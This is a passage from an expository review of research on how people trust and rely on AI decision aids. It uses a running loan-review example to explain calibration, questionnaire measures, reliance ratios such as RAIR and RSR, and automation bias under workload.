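- Self-confidence is the user's belief about how well they would do without the aid.

Suppose the reviewer has eight minutes left to review ten applications. They think the aid is poor, but they accept all ten recommendations because there is no time for anything else. They rely on the aid completely even though they have little trust in it. A log of their clicks would look the same as one from someone who thought the aid was perfect.

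High stakes can lead people to check an aid even when they trust it. A reviewer may believe, correctly, that the aid is right about large business loans 99 times in 100, and still check every one. If a wrong decision costs the bank 100,000 dollars, a one percent chance of error is an expected loss of 1,000 dollars per loan, far more than a 15-minute check costs.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a case in which a person's trust and behaviour don't match. Mary doesn't trust her new GPS, but she uses it on an unfamiliar route because some guidance is better than none. The GPS is accurate, so her distrust is mistaken, but her decision to use it is sensible. Halfway there she recognises a landmark and stops using the GPS, still believing it isn't very good. Mehrotra and colleagues count this as a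 failure of trust because the GPS was working well, but that seems harsh if Mary now knows the way. Whether she made a mistake depends on how well she can navigate on her own, so her confidence in herself matters as much as her opinion of the device.

Experiments support treating self-confidence separately from trust. Lee and See cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. An explanation could therefore change reliance without changing trust. If a chart draws a reviewer's attention to a debt they had overlooked, they may follow the recommendation because they are now less sure of themselves, even though their opinion of the model hasn't changed.

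### What people base their trust on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds:

- Performance is what the aid does, including its past record. The loan aid is right on 80 applications in 100.
- Process is how the aid works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended.

These correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in research on trust between people. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out that ability carries over to software reasonably well, but the other two fit awkwardly because software is not an agent with motives. Lee and See handled benevolence by looking to the designers, whose intentions the automation embodies. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) warn that users tend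 to assume a system will do them good even when its developers built it for selfish reasons.

Feature charts, rules and counterfactuals give users information about process. A confidence score is closer to information about performance, since it estimates how likely the aid is to be right on a particular case. None of them covers purpose, which users have to learn from training, documentation or a line on the screen such as "built for salaried applicants". Such a line may have a large effect early on. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose, before they had any record of its performance.

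People also infer one kind of information from another. If a chart shows that the model gave no weight to an applicant's seasonal earnings, the reviewer can guess that it does badly on ski instructors, and perhaps that its designers didn't have them in mind. This is a good argument for explaining process, because an overall accuracy figure would not reveal that weakness. But the guess depends on how accurately the chart describes the model, and readers may not make it at all. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots became more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. They suspect that concrete, realistic displays raise trust because of how they look, regardless of what the aid can do.

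### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is easiest to illustrate if trust is expressed as the number of recommendations in 100 that the reviewer expects to be right. The aid gets 80 right. A reviewer who expects 95 overtrusts it by 15 points, and one who expects 60 undertrusts it by 20. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking calibration while people use an AI system, subtracts an estimate of trustworthiness from an estimate of trust in the same way, and ignores gaps smaller than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10 points, a reviewer who expects 85 counts as well calibrated. With a threshold of 3, which might suit a riskier task, the same reviewer overtrusts the aid. (Attitudes don't really come in these units. Nobody knows what percentage a trust rating of 5 out of 7 stands for.)

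Resolution is how far trust varies when the aid's capability varies. Suppose that half of the 100 applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and that the aid is much better on the first group. Three reviewers have different expectations of it:

| | Salaried (50) | Self-employed (50) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's actual accuracy | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| Reviewer A expects | 80% | 80% | 80% |
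| Reviewer B expects | 76% | 44% | 60% |
| Reviewer C expects | 96% | 64% | 80% |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated overall but has no resolution, since A's trust stays the same despite a 32-point difference in accuracy. Reviewer B has full resolution but undertrusts the aid by 20 points throughout. Only Reviewer C has both good calibration and good resolution.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the aid or a particular time. Suppose the aid also copies income figures from payslips and gets 98 percent of them right. A reviewer who expects 89 percent accuracy from both functions has low functional specificity, and will waste time rechecking the figures and accept the recommendations too readily. If a new type of loan then cuts the accuracy of the recommendations from 80 to 60 percent, a reviewer who comes to expect 60 percent within days has high temporal specificity.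 A reviewer who still expects 78 percent a month later has low temporal specificity.

Reviewer A knows that the aid is wrong 20 times in 100 and so decides to overrule 20 recommendations, but can't tell which ones are wrong and picks them more or less at random. On average, 16 of those 20 recommendations were right and only 4 were wrong. A therefore makes 68 right decisions, compared with 80 for following the aid every time and 70 for the reviewer working alone. A's trust and rate of reliance both match the aid's accuracy of 80 percent. But A follows 80 percent of the right recommendations and 80 percent of the wrong ones, so A's discrimination, the difference between those two rates, is zero.

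Resolution helps reviewer C use checking time better than A. Assume again that a thorough check takes 15 minutes and always gives the right answer, so a reviewer can do 20 checks in 300 minutes. If A checks 20 applications at random and follows the aid on the rest, A will find about 4 errors and finish with 84 right decisions. If C checks 20 self-employed applicants instead, C will find about 7 errors and finish with 87. C still doesn't know which of the self-employed cases the aid got wrong. A table of past accuracy can't provide that information about individual cases, but an explanation attached to each recommendation might.

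### How trust changes with experience

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation: integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*, reviewed 127 studies and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or similar ones. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, give age and culture as examples of what shapes dispositional trust, and the type of task as an example of what shapes situational trust. For example, a new loan reviewer may start out disliking computers, trust the aid more on small loans than on large ones, and revise both views after a few weeks of using it.

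People who are disposed to trust are not necessarily gullible. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but they present this as a possibility for further study.

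Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model learned trust as ordinary memory. The people in their experiment searched aerial images for a target. On each trial they could take an instant hint from an automated assistant, which was right 70 percent of the time, or wait five seconds for a human commander's hint, which was always right. The computer model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome, then forms an expectation by blending memories of similar situations. The strength of a memory is

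log(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ) + noise

where each t is the time since one of the occasions on which the person had or recalled that experience, and d sets how fast memories fade. If d is 0.5, an occasion one minute ago adds 1 to the sum and an occasion 16 minutes ago adds 0.25, so it takes four of the older ones to equal the recent one. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability came out comparable to the ratings people gave. On this account calibration needs no special mental faculty, but it does need a representative set of experiences, and recent ones count for more than they should if the aid hasn't changed.

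An automated aid's failures also change trust more than its successes do, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). In each of 40 trials, participants tried to recognise an image, received the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. Failures lowered trust more when the final answer was wrong, and successes raised it more when the participant's initial answer had been wrong. Two reviewers who see the same record of successes and failures can therefore end up with different levels of trust, because one of them needed the help more.

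Early errors may do lasting damage to trust. Lee and See report that when automation began with low reliability and then improved, people's trust and reliance stayed lower than the improvement warranted. They explain that people don't use automation they distrust, so they don't see it improve and their distrust persists. New users are also prone to disappointment because, as Lucas and colleagues note, people commonly assume that machines are perfect until they see otherwise. Trust also depends on how predictable errors are. In studies that Lee and See cite, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one, which people could learn to work around.

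A more recent experiment found that late errors damaged trust more than early ones. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 classified images, with either no false alarm or one at the start, at the end or at a random point. Trust averaged slightly lower after a late error (3.01 out of 5) than after an early one (3.11). Most of the harm came from severe errors at the end, after which trust averaged 2.72, and the significant differences were all in a military scenario. In a social media scenario, some participants wrote that they came to trust the classifier after an early error.

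These findings are compatible. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, at the end, when a late error was recent and an early one had been followed by 13 correct classifications. Their participants also saw every output, even if they distrusted the classifier, so distrust could not lead to disuse and then to more distrust. People who are free to ignore a system after a bad first month may not see the later successes that could restore their trust.

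The loan reviewer gets slower and less complete feedback on the aid's performance than anyone in these experiments. A bad loan may take a year to default, and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The reviewer's trust will therefore probably depend on how often the aid agrees with them and how sensible its explanations sound, neither of which is strong evidence that the aid is right.

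### What counts as appropriate trust

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on appropriate trust published between 2012 and mid-2022. The most common term was "calibrated trust", in 16 papers, followed by "appropriate reliance" in 8 and "warranted trust" in 6. Researchers often use these terms interchangeably, and they define "appropriate trust" in several incompatible ways. Some mean a match between the system's perceived and actual performance. Others mean a justified belief that the system has suitable dispositions. One paper calculates appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people used the model's prediction when it was correct and rejected it when it was wrong. If the model is correct 80 percent of the time, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation without reading it scores 80 percent by that formula, and so does a reviewer who thinks poorly of the model but accepts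 everything for lack of time.

Warranted trust must also be caused by the aid's trustworthiness, so that trust would change if the aid did. This requirement is useful for judging explanations. A reviewer might correctly expect an aid to be 80 percent accurate because its charts look professional. That trust is well calibrated but unwarranted, and it will stay at 80 percent if the aid's accuracy drops to 60 percent.

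Mehrotra and colleagues propose sorting the terms by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions, and they reserve "appropriate trust" for beliefs that match the aid's actual trustworthiness. This removes much of the confusion, but they still call some kinds of behaviour "trust". It seems clearer to call behaviour "reliance", as Lee and See do.

A more radical response is to give up trust as a target, since an aid's mistakes do harm only when people act on them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes appropriate reliance, not trust, as the key objective of human factors research. The link between trust and reliance can also be weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found a quite low average correlation across people. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control,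 and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 army aviators manage four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their ratings after each trial predicted how long they used it. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but its result agrees with the larger literature.

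But these correlations mostly compare people with one another. A cautious person may rate every aid 3 out of 7 and an enthusiast may rate every aid 6, yet both may use an aid less after it fails. Lee and See describe an analysis that followed operators over time, in which an equation for gradual changes in trust accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in reliance. Habit may explain some of that fit, since the same analysis found that reliance has inertia. Trust can also affect how closely people watch the aid and other behavior that a count of accepted recommendations leaves out. Knowing whether people trust an aid also helps predict what they will do next. The reviewer who relied on the aid only for lack of time will probably stop using it when the queue gets shorter.

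The objection is right about how to judge success, since an explanation that raises trust ratings and makes people follow more wrong outputs has failed. But designers still need to know about trust to understand why people relied on the aid as they did, because a reviewer who distrusts a good aid needs different help from one who has no time to check a bad one.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibration as a goal for well-defined decisions, but argue that researchers have stretched it to decisions where nobody can say what the correct output would be, or where people are still working out what they want. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI system correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet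 ground and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the system about the distance, but the better question was whether to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, which calibration does not address. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI systems help people work out their goals and options. They concede that this is hard to evaluate, because few people would call a decision successful if it ended in a head injury, however good the reasoning behind it.

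Lending includes both kinds of decision. An applicant either would or would not repay a given loan, even if the bank never learns which, so a reviewer can trust the aid's recommendation too much or too little. The bank may also have to decide whether to offer a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor or accept more risk to serve seasonal workers, which depends on its options and goals. An aid that outputs only "approve" or "refuse" doesn't address those choices, even if it explains a refusal in more detail.

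## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by recording what they do. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. But an explanation can change people's questionnaire answers without changing their decisions, or the other way round.

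### Trust questionnaires

The most popular trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues wrote for the US Air Force. Most researchers cite the journal version from 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, so they treated them as two ends of a single scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the ratings for the five distrust statements and average all 12.

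Jian and colleagues' trust scale has several known faults. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, which checks questionnaires used in human-robot interaction research, point out that the team tested single words but built the final scale from statements. The team did not report how it turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether it ever tested the statements. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so an average above the midpoint is weak evidence that people trust a system.

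Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot got simple facts wrong, such as the colour of the sky, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The ratings clearly separated good systems from bad ones, but a model with a single trust factor fitted the data poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of its fit statistics still missed the researchers' chosen cut-off. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original work.

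Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. Suppose one loan reviewer averages 5 on the trust items and 5 on the distrust items, because the aid is good with salaried applicants and bad with self-employed ones. A new reviewer who has barely used the aid averages 3 on trust and 2.2 on distrust. If the distrust items are reverse-scored and averaged with the trust items, both reviewers get 4.17, even though the first has strong and possibly accurate views about the aid and the second has hardly any.

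It is less certain that distrust is a separate attitude. People sometimes misread negatively worded statements, which can make their answers to those statements cluster regardless of content. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but think trust and distrust should be kept separate on theoretical grounds. Scoring them separately is safer either way, because researchers can combine the scores later.

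Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation (TiA) questionnaire has 19 items. Some ask about the system's competence and predictability, and others about its developers' intentions, the user's familiarity with similar systems and the user's general tendency to trust. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) rates it at 62 percent. One criticism is that the items don't fully capture Körber's own definition of trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions. A person can rate a system as competent and still be unwilling to depend on it.

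The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items. Users rate their understanding of the system on four and its performance on five. Studies of explanations need to score the two parts separately. For example, a reviewer who learns from a chart that an automated aid ignores seasonal income may understand the aid better but rate its performance lower, and an overall average would hide both changes.

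Researchers have also written questionnaires specifically for AI, including a 16-item scale for laypeople that its developers tested on medical prediction systems. But many studies still adapt older scales or write a few items of their own. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the questionnaire they use. Few check whether the changed version still works. Even replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence" can matter, because people judge technology differently depending on what it is called.

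Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers and found that many trust scales distinguish beliefs about a system's performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analyse them separately. Two papers that did so found that the same intervention affected the three differently. Feature charts are mostly about process, so averaging the three could easily hide their effect.

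### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

Suppose a bank adds explanations to its loan aid and the reviewers' average trust rises from 4.2 to 4.9 out of 7. The increase is an improvement only if the reviewers had trusted the aid too little before, which the questionnaire can't show. Wischnewski and colleagues therefore excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation and did not relate trust to what the system could do.

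The included papers mostly gave some people a more reliable system and others a less reliable one, and counted trust as calibrated if the better system got higher ratings. But the better system can get higher ratings even when people overtrust both. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and the bad one 2.00. People could evidently tell them apart, but nobody can say whether 4.57 is too high or too low for a chatbot that has answered a few easy questions correctly.

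Other researchers correlate trust with reliability across several levels, which has a similar problem. A reviewer who underestimates every aid's reliability by 20 points would still get a correlation of 1, because correlation measures something close to resolution and reveals little about calibration.

A third method is to work out the best possible behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. People earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate. Delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This method gives an absolute standard for reliance, but trust still has to be guessed, because someone who delegates 18 images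 may only want less work.

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, measured trust calibration by asking people about it directly. The survey covered 342 AI users in South Korea, who each picked one AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Three of the statements were about whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. The survey did not record which kind of system people chose or how well it performed, so it can't show whether their trust was actually calibrated.

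People who trusted their system more also tended to think their trust was well calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and people who thought so reported relying on the system more (0.60). Rehman states that these are perceptions, and that people may feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. Before their ship ran aground, the crew of the Royal Majesty would probably have said that their trust in the navigation system matched its performance. The survey therefore can't show whether explanations calibrate trust, since one would expect the same results if explanations made people overconfident.

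### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Questionnaires and behavioural measures often produce different results. In *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021), 40 people used a public transport assistant in virtual reality. Explanations raised the trust they reported in questionnaires but not the trust researchers inferred from their behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

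Asking people how much they rely on a system works only a little better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of how much they relied on an AI system accounted for 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Reported reliance was higher among people who used the system's explanations more and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more.

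Questionnaires also interrupt the task. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues tried to estimate the answers from people's behaviour during the task instead. Fifteen people docked a simulated spacecraft 12 times, and each time chose a voltage setting with advice from an autonomous system. The researchers used the time people took to confirm the setting as a sign of trust, though a slow confirmation can mean either distrust of the advice or a hard decision. Behavioural measures of this kind could not accurately estimate questionnaire answers on their own, but they could when combined with information about the task and the participants.

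Studies of AI advice mostly use three simpler measures of behaviour:

- Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the aid's output.
- Switching is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer. It requires an answer from before the person saw the advice.
- Weight of advice applies to numbers, and measures how far a person moves towards the aid's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

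Suppose a reviewer thinks an applicant can safely borrow 10,000 dollars, the aid suggests 14,000, and the reviewer settles on 11,000. The reviewer moved 1,000 of the 4,000 dollars between their first answer and the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. When the aid suggests exactly 10,000, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so those cases are excluded. As *Annie, Are You Okay?* notes, people often discount advice that is further from their first answer, so two equally good aids can get different weights if one disagrees with users by more.

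None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. Agreement is also flawed because people can agree with an aid they have ignored. If the loan reviewer never looks at the recommendations, their decisions will still match 62 of the 100 by coincidence.

Measuring agreement separately for the aid's right and wrong recommendations doesn't remove agreement by coincidence. The reviewer who ignores the aid still matches 70 percent of its right recommendations and 30 percent of its wrong ones, because the reviewer is right 70 percent of the time. The difference of 0.40 would look like an ability to discriminate between good and bad advice, even though the reviewer never read the advice. To tell whether a person used the advice or just happened to agree with it, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone.

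### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gets this information with a two-step protocol from research on human advisers. In a recent example, *More Isn't Always Better*, participants read a profile of someone, made a prediction about that person and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to prove they had read the explanation. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

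Schemmer and colleagues use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. The remaining cases give two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals to switch to wrong advice / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

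Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low RAIR is underreliance, and a low RSR is overreliance.

In the loan example, the aid is right on 80 applications in 100 and the reviewer on 70. Assume their errors are independent, so the aid is as accurate on the applications the reviewer gets wrong as on the rest. Then both are right on 56 applications (80 percent of 70), only the aid is right on 24, only the reviewer is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. Now suppose the reviewer does all 100 applications with bare recommendations, and then a similar batch with an explanation attached to each. The invented results are as follows.

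| First answer | Aid | What the reviewer does | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps the answer | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches, now right | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Holds firm, still wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Holds firm, still right | 10 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches, now wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps the answer | 6 | 6 |

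Different measures give very different impressions of the explanations:

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Agreement | 78% | 92% |
| Switching | 42% | 79% |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| RSR | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Discrimination on disagreements | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The fall in RSR shows that the explanations persuaded the reviewer to switch more often, whether or not the aid was right. Accuracy has risen only to 80 percent, which the bank could get by accepting every recommendation. A researcher who reported only accuracy and RAIR would wrongly call the explanations a success.

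Discrimination combines the two ratios as RAIR plus RSR minus 1, which equals the rate of switching to right advice minus the rate of switching to wrong advice. Without explanations, the reviewer switches to right advice in 50 percent of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 29 percent, so discrimination is 0.21. With explanations, the rates are 83 and 71 percent, and discrimination falls to 0.12. A reviewer who always switches, never switches, or decides by tossing a coin scores zero.

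The aid is more accurate than the reviewer, so accuracy improved with explanations even though discrimination got worse. If the reviewer had switched equally often but on randomly chosen cases, average accuracy would have been 74.2 percent without explanations and 77.9 percent with them. The reviewer's judgement about when to switch therefore adds 3.8 percentage points without explanations and only 2.1 with them. Perfect judgement would bring accuracy to 94 percent, so the reviewer misses most of the possible benefit with or without explanations.

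Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The reviewer fails this test in both batches, since neither 78 nor 80 exceeds the aid's 80.

In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw a model's prediction after giving a first answer, and half also saw the words that had most influenced it. Highlighting the words raised RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39. RSR went from 0.72 to 0.69, a change that could easily be chance. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have found no effect. (One of its four items was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which is an odd thing to ask about software that sorts hotel reviews.)

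Without explanations, an RSR of 0.72 means that people switched to wrong advice 28 percent of the time, and an RAIR of 0.30 means that they switched to right advice 30 percent of the time. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the model predicted. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that they could. With highlighted words, the gap between the two switching rates grew from 2 points to about 8, a small improvement.

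A high score on one ratio can therefore result from stubbornness or deference. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off like the one in the loan example. Explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than feature-based ones, but to lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the drop in RSR could have been from 1 to 25 percent.

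### Three views of appropriate reliance

RAIR and RSR are far from universally used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and sorted them into three groups by their underlying view of appropriate reliance.

Ten took the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision. A person overrelies if they end up with a wrong answer after wrong advice, and underrelies if they end up with a wrong answer after right advice. In the loan example, this measure raises the overreliance count from 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations to 16. The reviewer had also got six of those 16 cases wrong alone, so the advice did not cause those errors.

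Another ten took the view of Schemmer and colleagues, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. It excludes those six cases and the 56 in which both were right.

The other two took the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which concerns how much influence a technology has over people and whether it does good or harm. This approach keeps all the cases and labels each by its result. When a reviewer drops a wrong answer for the aid's right one, the label is "beneficial over-reliance" under this view but correct AI reliance under the appropriateness view. The term "overreliance" can therefore have nearly opposite meanings in different papers.

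Raees and Papangelis found that the measures varied as much as the definitions did. Final accuracy was the most common, in 16 studies. Overreliance appeared in 13 but underreliance in only 8, so at least five studies measured one error without the other. RAIR appeared in ten studies and RSR in nine. The search left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these 22 are among the more careful ones. (The formulas in the review's appendix need some care too, since the one for weight of advice is upside down.)

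They conclude that trust ratings and plain agreement do not measure appropriate reliance, and they ask researchers to agree on common measures. The worked example supports the first point. Common measures will be harder to find for language models, because all these ratios can be calculated only when an answer is clearly right or wrong and a person either accepts it or doesn't. A reviewer who asks a language model to summarize an applicant's finances may keep two paragraphs, correct a third and miss an omission. The reviewer never makes a single decision to accept or reject the summary, and people may disagree about what a correct summary would be.

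### What changes when people answer first

Of the 22 experiments, 20 used a protocol with two or more steps. Such protocols show how the advice changed people's decisions, but they also put people in an unusual situation, because at most banks a reviewer would see the recommendation as soon as they opened the file.

Having to answer first makes people think about the case. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which makes people engage with a problem before they accept advice, among the interventions that have improved reliance. One form of it is to ask for a decision before showing the AI's answer. The two-step protocol does this to everyone in the experiment, including the group meant to show how people behave without an intervention, so it may underestimate how often people accept wrong advice at work. People may also defend an answer once they have given it, which would raise RSR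 and lower RAIR. But someone who knows a second chance is coming may put little effort into the first answer, and then it no longer shows what they would have decided alone.

The two-step protocol also changes what an explanation can do. A note about a doubtful income figure saves the most time if it appears with the file. After the reviewer has read everything and decided, the note can only support or challenge the decision. Two-step experiments therefore measure an explanation's persuasiveness better than its ability to direct attention. They also remove the time saving that may be the main reason for having the aid. A reviewer with eight minutes for ten applications would not write down ten decisions before looking at the recommendations.

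Dropping the cases in which the person and the aid agree also hides some of the aid's effects on reviewers. The bank has no other protection in the 6 applications that both get wrong. If an explanation reveals that the aid recommended approval because it misread a payslip, the reviewer may realise that they misread it too and change their decision. Schemmer and colleagues regard such corrections as valuable but classify them as collaboration, so neither RAIR nor RSR includes them. The ratios also omit the harm done when a wrong answer from the aid makes a reviewer more sure of the same wrong answer. Confidence ratings before and after the advice can detect this.

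Finally, each ratio is based on fewer decisions than it appears to be. In the hotel review experiment, the model was right on 8 of each person's 16 reviews, and people were right a little over half the time on their own. A typical person therefore had about four chances to switch to right advice and about four to resist wrong advice, so a single decision could change either ratio by 0.25. The cases also differ from person to person. An expert's RAIR includes only the few cases the expert got wrong, which are probably hard, while a beginner's includes many easy ones. If the expert scores lower, the reason may be harder cases rather than greater stubbornness.

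Researchers can avoid some of these problems by showing the advice from the start and using a separate group, with no aid, to estimate what people would decide alone. This is closer to real use and preserves any time the aid saves, but it only compares group averages. If accuracy is 80 percent with the aid and 70 percent without it, researchers can't tell which decisions the aid changed, or how often it led people to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone.

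## How workload changes reliance

A loan reviewer can check an odd-looking recommendation against the payslips, but will probably do so less often when the queue is long, and so let more of the aid's mistakes through. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) reviewed the research and concluded that people tend to depend more on automation as their tasks get harder, although a few studies found the reverse.

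This could happen for two main reasons. Other tasks may take up the attention that monitoring needs, so people miss errors they wanted to catch. Or people may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the time. An AI explanation that makes checking easier should help someone who skips checks to save time, but it may do nothing for someone who never looks at it.

### Complacency and automation bias

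Automation complacency is watching an automated system too little, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two errors that result from automation bias: acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information (an error of commission), and failing to act because the aid gave no warning (an error of omission).

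Suppose the loan aid copies income figures from payslips and one day starts reading the wrong column. A complacent reviewer has stopped comparing the figures with the payslips and doesn't notice. On another application the figures are correct, but the aid recommends refusal because of a debt that the applicant's bank statements show she has repaid. A reviewer who refuses her without opening the statements commits an error of commission. If the aid is supposed to flag forged documents, a reviewer who approves a forged application because no flag appeared commits an error of omission.

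So complacency is a failure to watch closely enough, while automation bias is a failure in making the decision, though the forged application could count as either. Researchers disagree about whether these are separate phenomena, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is still useful when thinking about explanations, because an explanation attached to a recommendation might correct a reviewer who is about to accept it, but it can't help with the copied figures if the reviewer no longer looks at them.

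### Attention and competing tasks

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which most earlier work had treated separately, and proposed that attention links them. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A reliable aid seems to need the least watching, so people give it less attention. Experts are also susceptible to complacency, and simple practice does not prevent it.

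In the classic 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people simplified flying tasks on a computer. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The automation sometimes missed a fault, which the participant was supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

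After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do and the automation's constant reliability gave them no reason to keep looking.

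Some of the studies in Patton's review suggest that busy people can neglect to monitor automation even when they don't especially trust it. In one study, people spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose, but their trust and reliance did not change. In another, they looked at it less and also trusted it less. People who report more trust do tend to look at automation less, but the average correlation is only −0.31, which accounts for under a tenth of the variation.

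The attention account fits less well when people have only one task. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that automation bias also occurs in single tasks, and that it becomes more likely when it is harder to verify that the automation is working correctly. The loan reviewer's only task is reading the file. If the reviewer still accepts wrong recommendations, a more likely reason is the effort of checking them.

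### When a check is worth its cost

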